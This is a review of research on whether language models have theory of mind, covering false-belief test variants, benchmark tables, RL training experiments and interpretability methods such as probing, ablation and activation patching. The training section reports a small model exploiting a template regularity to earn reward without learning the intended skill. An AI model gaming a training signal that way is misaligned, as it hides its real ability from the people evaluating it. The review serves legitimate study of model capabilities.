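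The added sentence also nearly gives away the answer. Still, the misleading label remained in the story, and GPT-4 no longer followed it. So GPT-4 wasn't just matching labels to beliefs, and it could use information about what the character knew when given it. The reminders in SimpleToM had a similar effect.

GPT-4 could also infer knowledge from looking in a more ordinary case. In Kosinski's popcorn story, it answered correctly 88.5% of the time when Sam opened the bag and looked inside, and 99.6% of the time when her cousin told her. If GPT-4 had an intervening variable for what Sam knows, opening the bag and hearing from her cousin changed it, but looking through the plastic usually didn't. Either an internal model or a collection of separate rules could fail to use a cue like this, so the failure is much stronger evidence against a complete model of other minds than against a single one.

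People might not do perfectly either. Pi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues in which people did relatively poorly on the transparent version.

### New alterations and reasoning models

Ullman declined to publish a program for generating more alterations, because developers could train language models on its output. He admitted that even the eight published examples could be used this way. de Haan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories for their January 2026 study of reasoning models. The table gives the average score on two questions about each story. For each question, a model earned 1 point for a right answer with sound reasoning, and half a point for coming close or for switching between a right and a wrong answer with a proper explanation.

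| Alteration | Claude | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok 3 mini | Claude without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent shoe box, wrong label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Driver can't read a road sign | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Friend says to ignore the label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Character wrote the label himself | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Flower moved between transparent containers | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
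| Flower moved from on one thing to on another | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Character hears about the move by phone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

This is a big improvement on GPT-3.5, but the result comes from only one story per alteration. Newer models may well outperform these 2025 models.

De Haan and colleagues think the language models failed the two flower stories because they can't picture the scene. However, the same models mostly passed the story about the transparent shoe box, which states that you can see what is inside. The flower stories leave the reader to work out what is visible. They also omit the sentence in Ullman's "on" version that says the character looks around the room. Since the character has just walked in and the question is where he will look for the flower, some people might well give the "wrong" answer too, but De Haan and colleagues didn't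 test any people.

Claude's summary of its reasoning about the second flower story is harder to excuse. It listed the events correctly and called the story "a classic false belief task", but did not take into account that the flower was in plain view. Claude seems to have used a heuristic triggered by a familiar plot, even though it was reasoning step by step.

De Haan and colleagues interpret the overall gains as robustness. They cite a finding that reinforcement learning mostly makes language models better at finding answers they could already produce, without adding new ways of reasoning. In one example without reasoning, Claude answered that a man who had put toys in a box and labelled it "nike shoes" believed it contained shoes. When asked why, it corrected itself, saying he would remember what he had put in.

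This interpretation is plausible, but they haven't tested it directly. They suggest comparing reasoning models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, giving each many attempts at a question. That works well for mathematics, where a lucky guess is unlikely. If a question has only two possible answers, a model that guesses will get it right within a few attempts, so the experimenter would need to check the reasoning too.

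Other results in their paper don't fit well with a general gain in robustness. These results come from tests that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025, using a reworded set of Sally-Anne stories.

| Language model | Character has a false belief | Character has a true belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
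| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

When o3-mini reasoned for longer, it got nearly all the false-belief questions right and most of the true-belief questions wrong, and its average score didn't change. It seems to have become more inclined to treat characters as mistaken without getting better at telling when they were. The false-belief scores alone would have made its theory of mind look almost perfect. The larger o1 improved slightly with more effort.

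### What word statistics explain

Studies of a few commercial language models can't show how common an ability is or what it depends on. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used 12 scenarios, each in 16 versions. In some versions a character sees somebody move an object, and in others the character is away at the time. The versions also varied whether the object's old or new location was mentioned first and last. Every passage mentioned both locations twice, so rules based on the order or frequency of mention couldn't do better than chance.

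For each passage, the researchers compared the probabilities each language model gave to the two places. Whether the character had seen the move had a statistically significant effect on these probabilities in 14 of the 41 models (34%), always in the right direction. Some of the other 27 may have shown an effect too small to detect with 12 scenarios. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people. Models ten times larger were about 8 percentage points more accurate on average.

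Trott and colleagues also asked how much of the human pattern the language models could explain. For all 41 models, predictions of people's answers based on the model's probabilities improved when they also included whether the character had seen the move. So what these models had learned from text did not fully explain how people respond to someone else's knowledge.

Experience with language might also explain a smaller effect. People were more likely to attribute a false belief when the last sentence began "John thinks" than when it began "John looks". Language models showed the same bias, and the size of the human effect was well within the range of theirs. Writers probably tend to use "thinks" when somebody may be wrong, and readers could learn this pattern. The same bias may help explain why GPT-3.5 was so much more confident that Mark *thought* the cat was in the basket than that he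 would *look* there.

Learning from "word statistics" is compatible with both explanations of success, because a network could use those statistics to build either an internal model of what characters know or a long list of rules. The rule about when the character was last in the room would get all 192 passages right. The study is good evidence that text alone can teach a language model some sensitivity to what people know, but it can't show how the model stores what it has learned.

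### Training on theory-of-mind tests

Training experiments test what a language model learns by comparing its scores before and after training. Practice on one kind of social task should raise scores on other kinds if it improves an internal model of other minds, but not if it only teaches heuristics specific to that task.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, ran this experiment using reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion adjustable numbers. The model made several attempts at each question, writing out its reasoning and then an answer. A program gave each attempt 1 point for the right answer and 0.1 for the right format, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Training then made high-scoring attempts more likely.

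They trained on three collections of questions, separately and in every combination, with 900 examples from each. HiToM contains template-based stories in which people come and go and objects move. FANToM contains conversations that people join and leave, so some miss information. ExploreToM contains stories that its designers chose because they were difficult for language models. They used two other sets only for testing: OpenToM, which also has stories about moved objects, and a group of FANToM questions that require a list of everyone who knows something instead of a choice between two answers.

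| Trained on | HiToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (told to reason step by step) | 44.4% | 27.0% | 57.5% | 59.2% | 43.0% |
| HiToM | 82.9% | 18.5% | 56.9% | 59.9% | 45.8% |
| FANToM | 41.7% | 91.5% | 54.4% | 59.9% | 40.9% |
| ExploreToM | 37.1% | 14.5% | 85.1% | 60.0% | 43.2% |
| All three | 81.2% | 92.0% | 81.1% | 59.4% | 41.8% |

The language model's scores rose dramatically on the collection it was trained on, but hardly changed or fell on the others. One possible exception is that scores on the simplest OpenToM questions rose from 79% to 90% after training on FANToM. With 100 questions and so many comparisons, that could easily be chance.

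The FANToM list questions are the most relevant to whether the language model learned a shared representation. They use the same kind of conversation as the training questions, and the right answers depend on the same facts about who heard what. If training had improved a representation of each person's knowledge, we would expect both types of answer to improve. Compiling a list is harder, which could hide some of the benefit, but after a gain of more than 60 points on one type of question, the lack of any gain on the other is surprising. Part of the FANToM gain may have come from dropping a bias, since the untrained model scored far below the 50% expected from guessing.

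### Better at the harder questions

HiToM questions come in four orders. A first-order question asks where Anne thinks the chocolate is, a second-order question asks where Anne thinks Ben thinks it is, and so on. Higher-order questions should be harder, and they mostly were for the untrained language model.

| Trained on | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
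| Nothing | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| Orders one to three | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| Order four only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |

After training on the first three orders, the language model did best on fourth-order questions, which it had not been trained on. We would expect someone who had learned how beliefs about beliefs work to succeed on longer chains too, but not to find it easier to work out what four people think about each other than what one person thinks. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model was exploiting some regularity in the templates.

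They don't identify the regularity, but an invented example shows how one could arise. Suppose five people leave a room one at a time, and someone still there moves the chocolate after each departure. Anne thinks Ben thinks the chocolate is where it was when the first of the two left, because that was the last time they both saw it. The rule "answer with the place where it was first put" is therefore right whenever a question names the first of the five to leave. First-order questions name one person and fourth-order questions name four, so the rule is right for 20% of first-order questions, 40% of second-order, 60% of third-order and 80% of fourth-order. The scores after training on order four alone rise in much the same way, although real HiToM stories are more complicated.

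### Whether a richer training set would help

Other training results are more encouraging. Sarangi and Salam cite a 2025 study by Yi-Long Lu and colleagues in which reinforcement learning improved theory-of-mind scores, though they think the study left open how far the improvement generalises. They also cite work in which reinforcement learning on artificial logic puzzles made a language model better at mathematics, which shows that the skills it teaches can transfer, at least in formal subjects.

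Sarangi and Salam's experiment used one small language model and rewarded only the final answer. If the templates allow a shortcut that earns full marks, training doesn't favor anything more general. Their result doesn't show that a language model would also find a shortcut in a training set designed to make shortcuts fail. Of the Othello networks that Vafa and colleagues examined, the one trained on more varied games came close to a unified model of the board. But Sarangi and Salam's model still did no better on OpenToM after training on all three collections together, which varied widely in style. It may matter more to vary how characters come to know things than to vary the style.

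Researchers could test for a shared representation more directly by teaching a language model one new cue, such as the blue flag that means the chocolate is in the box. They would train a model that ignores the flag only on questions about where Sally will look, then ask it what Sally will tell a friend and whether an empty basket will surprise her. If those answers also changed without training on those questions, they would probably depend on something that the "look" answers also use. The training might only have made the model say "box" more often, so the test should include stories in which Sally sees the flag but doesn't know what it means. None of the answers should change in those stories.

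## Looking inside the network for a shared mechanism

The blue-flag experiment would test only indirectly whether a language model's answers about Sally rely on a shared mechanism inside the network. In open-weight models, researchers can look for that mechanism directly because they can read and change every number the network computes.

A language model processes text in layers (Llama-3-70B has 80). At each layer it has a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and other components transform each token's list separately. The final list for the last token determines the probability of each possible next word. If a language model has an internal model of other minds, that model must be somewhere in its activations and the adjustable numbers that produce them.

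### Reading, damaging and transplanting

Probing tests whether a network's activations contain a piece of information. A researcher runs a language model on many stories about Sally, records the activations, and trains a simple classifier to predict from them whether Sally thinks the chocolate is in the basket or the box. If the classifier is right about new stories, the activations contain that information. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wentao Zhu and colleagues could read different characters' beliefs in this way.

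The language model may not use that information, though. Suppose the activations record whether Sally was in the room and where the chocolate was at each point. The classifier could learn to combine these two facts even if the language model never does.

*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) uses a more elaborate kind of probing that has the same problem. Li and colleagues ran one copy of a language model on a negotiation, transferred its activations from a single layer into a second copy, and prompted the second copy to state what each negotiator wanted. For one negotiator's desires, the answers were right 41% of the time with activations from layer 2 of Llama-3-8B, close to the baseline of 40%, and only 2% of the time with activations from layer 24. Li and colleagues conclude that language models encode mental states mainly in their early layers. But early activations still closely resemble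 the words, so the second copy may have recovered the dialogue from them and inferred the desires on its own. The drop at layer 24 may only mean that the second copy couldn't interpret activations from so deep in the network.

Ablation means switching off part of the network, usually by setting some activations to zero, and seeing which abilities get worse. If the network gets worse at both predicting and explaining Sally's behaviour, the two abilities may depend on the same part. But the ablation may have damaged something many abilities need, just as cutting off a building's electricity stops both the lift and the oven without showing much about how either works.

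A damaged network may also have another way to get the answer. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) reports that switching off three attention heads in a vision-language model reduced its accuracy on a reasoning task to chance when it answered directly. When the damaged model reasoned step by step, it got every answer right.

Patching copies activations from one run of the network into another. A researcher might run the network on a story in which Sally thinks the chocolate is in the basket, and replace some of the activations with those from a story in which she thinks it is in the box. If the network's answer changes from "basket" to "box", the copied activations affect the answer. They might encode Sally's belief, but if they come from just before the network answers, they might only encode the word "box".

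Copying fewer activations helps, but researchers often choose which ones to copy by searching for whatever changes the answer. A flexible search can find activations that change the answer when copied, even if the network doesn't normally use them. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) acknowledge this danger in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* and restrict their search to reduce it.

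### What a collection of heuristics looks like

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced how several language models do simple arithmetic. They found that most of the accuracy came from a small set of neurons. Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and makes matching answers more likely.

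Suppose the sum is 47 + 36. One neuron favours answers from 70 to 90, another favours answers from 80 to 100, and a third favours answers ending in 3. None of them adds the two numbers, but 83 gets the most support.

A language model could answer questions about Sally in much the same way. Some neurons would respond to her leaving the room and others to the first place the story mentions, and each would make some answers more likely. Switching off one neuron would mostly affect the model's answers about stories that fit that neuron's pattern. Nothing in the network would represent what Sally believes.

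A network that plays Othello shows that heuristics can also produce a shared representation. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it only on lists of moves, but they could read the state of the board from its activations. When they changed those activations, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) later found that many of the network's neurons apply narrow rules about a few squares, such as which discs change colour after a move on one square. So the network seems to work out the state of the board using many such rules, and then use that to choose its moves.

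A language model might work out beliefs like this too, with one rule for when Sally watches the move, another for when she hears about it by telephone and another for when she reads a note. If all of these rules set the same variable, and many different answers depended on it, that variable would be an intervening variable in Whiten's sense. Finding heuristics inside a language model therefore doesn't rule out an internal model. We also need to know whether the heuristics produce answers directly or set a variable that the answers share.

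### Borrowing a method from brain imaging

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) examines, across a wide range of tasks, whether language models use the same parts for theory of mind and for pragmatics. Pragmatics is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony and hints.

Tsvilodub and colleagues first gave 48 language models from seven families 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions. The models' average scores on the two correlated at 0.68. Larger models tend to do better on most things, so a correlation like this can arise without any shared representation of minds. The researchers partly addressed this by showing that, among models of similar size and type, theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two tests of general language ability did. But both kinds of questions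 might depend on careful reading of stories, which the language tests hardly measure because they use single sentences.

The team then adapted a method that Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher had used to study the brain. Saxe and Kanwisher had people read stories about false beliefs, along with control stories, including some about out-of-date photographs, and looked for brain regions that were more active during the belief stories. Tsvilodub's team did the same with individual activations, which they call units, in 20 of the language models.

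They used four sets of stories. One was based on Saxe and Kanwisher's materials, and the others covered irony and deceit, strategic games, and harmful intentions. In one of the games, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch turns her offer into one euro, and Ben angrily rejects it. The belief question is whether Ben thinks Nora is trying to cheat him, and the control question is how much money he will have.

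For each unit, the researchers compared activations just before the answer in the two kinds of story. They selected the units with the largest reliable differences, up to 1% of the total. They made eight selections, some from single sets and some from combinations. Three of these applied a stricter rule, requiring each unit to distinguish every kind of belief story from every kind of control. They then set the selected units to zero and tested the language model again. As a comparison, they zeroed the same number of units that had barely distinguished the two kinds of story.

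If theory of mind and pragmatics share a mechanism, switching off the selected units should reduce both scores, and by more than switching off the comparison units does. It should also leave general language ability intact. The table gives the fall in log-odds across all eight selections and for four of them separately. A fall of 0.25 would reduce a score of 70% to about 64.5%, and a fall of 0.59 to about 56%. An asterisk means the 95% interval excludes zero.

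| Stories used to find the units | Fall in theory of mind | Extra fall over comparison units | Fall in pragmatics | Extra fall over comparison units | Fall in language ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight selections | 0.25* | 0.06* | 0.30* | 0.07* | 0.13 |
| False beliefs and desires | 0.34* | 0.27* | 0.39* | 0.22* | 0.20 |
| Strategic games | 0.59* | 0.49* | 0.58* | 0.50* | 0.36* |
| Harmful intentions | 0.19* | −0.11 | 0.16* | −0.08 | 0.08 |
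| Irony and deceit | 0.14* | −0.05 | 0.23* | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The main predictions held across all eight selections. Both scores fell, and they fell more than when the researchers switched off the comparison units. But switching off the comparison units still caused drops about three quarters as large, so most of the damage had little to do with how strongly a unit responded to minds.

The prediction that pragmatic ability would fall more than general language ability failed, because the estimated difference was 0.17 with an interval that included zero (−0.07 to 0.41). Tsvilodub and colleagues count the lack of a reliable fall in language ability as a success for their hypothesis, but the data are compatible with a fall of up to 0.35, which is larger than the estimated fall in theory of mind.

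The results also depended heavily on which stories the researchers used to find the units. The extra damage came from switching off units found with the false-belief and game stories. Units that responded to irony and deceit should have mattered most for pragmatics, but switching them off did no more harm than switching off the comparison units, which Tsvilodub's team found puzzling. The game units had the largest effect on theory of mind and pragmatics, but they also affected general language ability.

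The researchers also tested 13 of the damaged language models on entity tracking, in which the model reads what each of several boxes contains and then has to say what is in one of them. The task involves no people, but for most of the selections, including those based on false beliefs and on games, performance fell more on this task than on theory of mind or pragmatics. Performance on analogies fell less.

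Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics may share both social reasoning and entity tracking. That is possible, but the ablations would have had much the same effect if the two shared only entity tracking, because a network that can't track the boxes also can't track where Sally left the chocolate. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that different social tasks use some of the same units, but weak evidence that those units represent minds.

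### A few numbers that matter too much

Changing an even smaller part of a network can impair theory of mind. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimated which of a language model's adjustable numbers most influenced its answers to theory-of-mind questions. They replaced these numbers with an average value, except for those that also mattered greatly for ordinary text. They changed as little as 0.001% of the numbers, or 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

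When Wu and colleagues changed selected numbers inside language models, average scores on a version of Kosinski's tasks fell by 6 to 23 percentage points in 13 of the 14 models that encode word order in the usual way. Changing numbers at random had no comparable effect. However, they tried several amounts of change for each model and reported the one that lowered its theory-of-mind scores most, which would tend to exaggerate the effect.

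The changes also made the language models worse at copying text, and most of the models did worse on a general exam. Wu's team traced the damage to how the networks keep track of word positions. They found no small set of numbers with a similar effect in Jamba, a language model that encodes word order differently. In a press release from Stevens Institute of Technology, Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, suggested that language models use these patterns for tracking words to form internal "beliefs". That may be true, but the models evidently also use the patterns to copy text.

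The averages also conceal a change in which questions two of the language models got right.

| What happens in the story | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before | After | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong label misleads the character | 87.5% | 96.0% | 18.5% | 54.5% |
| Somebody tells the character the truth | 89.5% | 66.5% | 77.0% | 40.0% |
| The character opens the container | 41.0% | 17.0% | 58.0% | 45.5% |
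| Average of all eight kinds of question | 60.8% | 51.7% | 38.3% | 38.1% |

After the damage, both got better at recognising that a label had misled someone and worse at recognising that someone knew the truth. They seem to have become more likely to treat characters as mistaken, as o3-mini did when it reasoned for longer. A researcher who measured only false-belief accuracy would have concluded that the damage improved theory of mind in both.

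### Looking up what Bob believes

Prakash and colleagues give the most detailed account so far of how a language model answers a question about belief. They wrote simple stories in which, for example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla then fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that person has no way of knowing. They instructed the model that people form beliefs only by acting or observing. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-70B, with 80 cases in each.

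The mechanism works rather like a cloakroom, where half of a numbered ticket stays on the coat and the owner keeps the other half:

1. The network labels the people, containers and drinks by order. Bob is the first person, the bottle is the first container and beer is the first drink.
2. It copies the labels for Bob and the bottle to the word "beer", where they sit alongside the label "first drink".
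3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it copies their labels to the end of the text. Attention heads match these with the copies at "beer" and bring back the label "first drink".
4. The network uses that label to find the word "beer" and gives it as the answer.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The first fetches a label and the second fetches a word, and the researchers tested this difference with a pair of stories. In one, the question is about Carla's cup and the answer is "coffee", the second drink. In the other, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers copied activations at the end of the text from the tea story into the coffee story. If those activations carried the answer, the network should output "tea". If they carried the label "first drink", it should output "beer", the first drink in the coffee story, which is the right answer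 to neither question.

Copying activations from layers 34 to 52 consistently made the network output "beer", while copying them from after layer 56 made it output "tea" in all 80 cases. The "beer" result is much stronger evidence than an ordinary change of answer, because activations that merely carried the word "tea" couldn't have produced it.

A third lookback handles stories that state who can see whom. When a story says that Bob can observe Carla, the network attaches a marker to that sentence and uses it to look up information about Carla. By changing the activations for that sentence, the researchers could change the answer about Bob's belief from "unknown" to the drink he would have seen. They aren't sure exactly what information the network fetches, but they suspect it is Carla's label.

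So the language model does more than match the surface of the story to an answer. However, most of the mechanism Prakash and colleagues found keeps track of who goes with what. The network could use the same lookups to answer "What did Bob put in the bottle?", which has nothing to do with belief. The way the network processes the sentence about who can see whom comes closest to representing someone's knowledge. But the characters in these stories are either right or have no belief, so the stories don't test how the network represents a mistaken belief.

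### The same procedure in different places

Prakash and colleagues also tested Llama-3-70B on stories from BigToM, which has more varied tasks, including some about false beliefs. They couldn't repeat every experiment, because changing one detail often made a story incoherent. The experiments they could repeat gave similar results. For example, activations from layers 33 to 51 carried a label for the answer, and activations after layer 59 carried the answer itself.

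The language model seems to follow the same procedure for both kinds of story, but it stores the information differently. At each layer, only some combinations of activations carry the label, and these combinations differed substantially between the two kinds.

This poses a problem for the idea of a single internal model, which requires the system to reuse the same representations, not just similar ones. If the representations are separate, correcting one doesn't correct the other, however similar they are. But some of the difference could come from the method, which searches for the combinations that best change the answers. A direct test would use the combinations found in one kind of story to change beliefs in the other. Prakash and colleagues leave the question to future work.

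The mechanism also appeared in two other language models, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen also used it for stories with three people, containers and drinks, as long as nobody could see anyone else. None of the three models could reliably answer questions about three people when some of them could see each other.

### Beliefs, facts and photographs

Steele and colleagues studied how a language model keeps what someone believes separate from what is true. They gave the model very short texts, such as one in which Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red, and had it complete a sentence about either what Anna thinks or the cup's real colour.

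Some texts state a belief outright. In others, the language model has to infer it, for example from the fact that Carol saw Anna paint the cup blue but didn't see Ben paint it red. Steele and colleagues searched for a small part of the activations that controlled the answer when the belief was stated, then used it to change the answer when the belief had to be inferred. In language models without instruction training, this worked 74% to 97% as well as using a part chosen for inferred beliefs, and a part chosen for inferred beliefs also worked on stated ones.

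Two quite different cues therefore seem to feed into one representation, as an intervening variable requires. But the same part of the activations also controlled answers about the cup's real colour, so it isn't specific to belief. The researchers changed it just before the network answered, so it may only hold the colour the network is about to name.

A second part, called a router, determines whether the network answers with Anna's colour or the real one. Copying it from a question about belief into a question about reality changed which colour the network chose, but did not bring over the colour from the first text. A separate router did the reverse. The results were similar in three families of language models.

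So these networks represent the difference between what Anna thinks and what is true. But the same team's companion paper reports similar routers for fiction, counterfactuals and other times, so the mechanism may be a general way of choosing between versions of a scene. The researchers also asked only about an object's colour or, in one version, its material, and say they did not test whether the network uses a belief to predict an action.

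*A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth, found similar evidence by comparing false beliefs with out-of-date photographs in Qwen2.5-14B. A group of attention heads in the middle layers tracked whether an earlier representation still matched the world. Intervening on these heads affected answers about both beliefs and photographs. A different group of heads, in later layers, retrieved the answer.

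Sahin concludes that language models may solve classic false-belief tasks with a general mechanism for noticing that a representation is out of date, rather than with a mechanism dedicated to minds or by memorising stories. The thesis provides the most direct evidence so far for this third explanation of success on the Sally-Anne task. However, it covers only one fairly small language model, and general reasoning should work best on the classic task. Photographs also have no desires and don't act on what they show, so a shared mechanism for out-of-date information doesn't rule out a further mechanism that combines beliefs with desires.

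### Training the representation

Li and colleagues used their two copies of a language model both to read mental states and to improve the model's social skills. They were concerned about a gap like the one in SimpleToM. In their example, a model correctly infers that the other negotiator wants firewood, but then offers water.

They asked the second copy what each negotiator believed, wanted and intended, and compared its answers with labels from people. They used the errors to adjust only the early layers of the first copy, until the activations it passed on led to better answers. Then they instructed the second copy to write the next line of the negotiation instead.

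Human judges scored 100 such replies from 0 to 1 on how well they considered the other side's mental states. The average rose from 0.17 to 0.49 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.14 to 0.57 for Qwen2.5-7B. Training the second copy on the same questions as well gave averages of only 0.31 and 0.24, respectively.

Training on questions about mental states therefore improved how the language models acted. This is more encouraging than Sarangi and Salam's experiment, in which training on one collection of questions didn't help with others. But Li and colleagues tested the models' replies on the same kind of dialogue used in training, so the models didn't have to apply what they had learned to unfamiliar situations. The training may also have just made each side's wishes more prominent, as a reminder would. In any case, the result shows what researchers can add to a language model. Before the training,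 the models may not have used one representation for both inference and action.

### Changing one belief

The most decisive experiment would change only the language model's representation of one belief, then check whether its predictions, explanations and judgments all changed to match. A common cause behind all three would be a sign of a single rule. Patching, which replaces selected activations inside the network, lets researchers test a suspected common cause directly instead of inferring it from patterns of error.

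The experimenter would start with kitchen stories in which Anne moves the chocolate from the basket to the box while Sally is away, and matching stories in which Sally watches the move. Using only questions about where Sally will look, the experimenter would find a small part of the language model's activations that changes the answer from "basket" to "box" when copied from the stories where Sally watches into those where she is away. The experimenter should copy it before the model reads the question, so that the copied part can't just be the answer to that question.

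The experimenter would then stop searching, make the same change again, and ask other questions in separate conversations. If the change affects a shared representation of Sally's belief, the answers should be as follows.

| Question | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Where will Sally look for the chocolate? | basket | box |
| Will an empty basket surprise her? | yes | no |
| She goes to the basket. Does she probably want chocolate? | yes | no |
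| She tells Ben that the chocolate is in the basket. Is she lying? | no | yes |
| Where is the chocolate really? | box | box |
| Ben was also away. Where does he think it is? | basket | basket |
| Sally took a photograph before the move. Where is the chocolate in it? | basket | basket |

The first four answers should change because they depend on Sally's belief, and the last three should stay the same. If only the first answer changes, the experimenter has found a rule for predicting searches. If the answer about the photograph changes too, the representation probably isn't specific to minds.

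The language model may make mistakes even without a patch, so the experimenter needs a baseline. Suppose the model predicts that Sally will be surprised in 90% of the stories where she misses the move and 10% of those where she watches it. If the patch lowers the first figure from 90% to 20%, it reproduces 70 of the 80 percentage points between the two kinds of story, so the prediction depends largely on the part that the experimenter found. If the figure falls only to 80%, the prediction depends mostly on something else.

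Next, the experimenter would test the same part of the activations, without searching again, in stories very different from the kitchen story. For example, Sally might be on holiday when a colleague moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, or out of the room when someone swaps two playing cards. If the answers changed in these stories too, that would be strong evidence that the language model reuses one representation of what people believe.

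A negative result would be harder to interpret. The language model might represent Sally's belief in several places, and the patch might change only one of them. Or the model might not compute her belief until it processes the question. Steele and colleagues found that their networks reread the text when given a question, instead of keeping each belief in a dedicated store. In that case, the experimenter should change the representation of the fact that Sally missed the move, as Prakash and colleagues did with the sentence about who can see whom.

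Reasoning models raise a further difficulty because they may write down "Sally thinks it is in the basket" and then rely on that sentence. The experimenter would have to edit the sentence as well as the activations. Those edits could still reveal a single internal model, but part of it would be in the text.

Researchers don't have to search for where a network represents beliefs if they build in a place for them. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a network that predicts an agent's goal from its movements and has separate channels for beliefs and desires. But a dedicated channel can still get the agent's beliefs wrong. This one was right about 76% of individual beliefs, most of which were true and easy to guess, but it scored 33% on a measure of how well it identified false beliefs.

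No published study seems to have run the whole experiment on a language model. Prakash and colleagues come closest to changing one person's knowledge before asking the question, but they asked only what that person believed. Steele and colleagues showed that stated and inferred beliefs share a representation, but they also tested only one kind of answer about belief. Tsvilodub and colleagues covered many kinds of answer, but they switched off large groups of units instead of changing a belief. An experimenter could start with Prakash and colleagues' stories, make Bob aware of what Carla poured, and then ask where he would go for a coffee.
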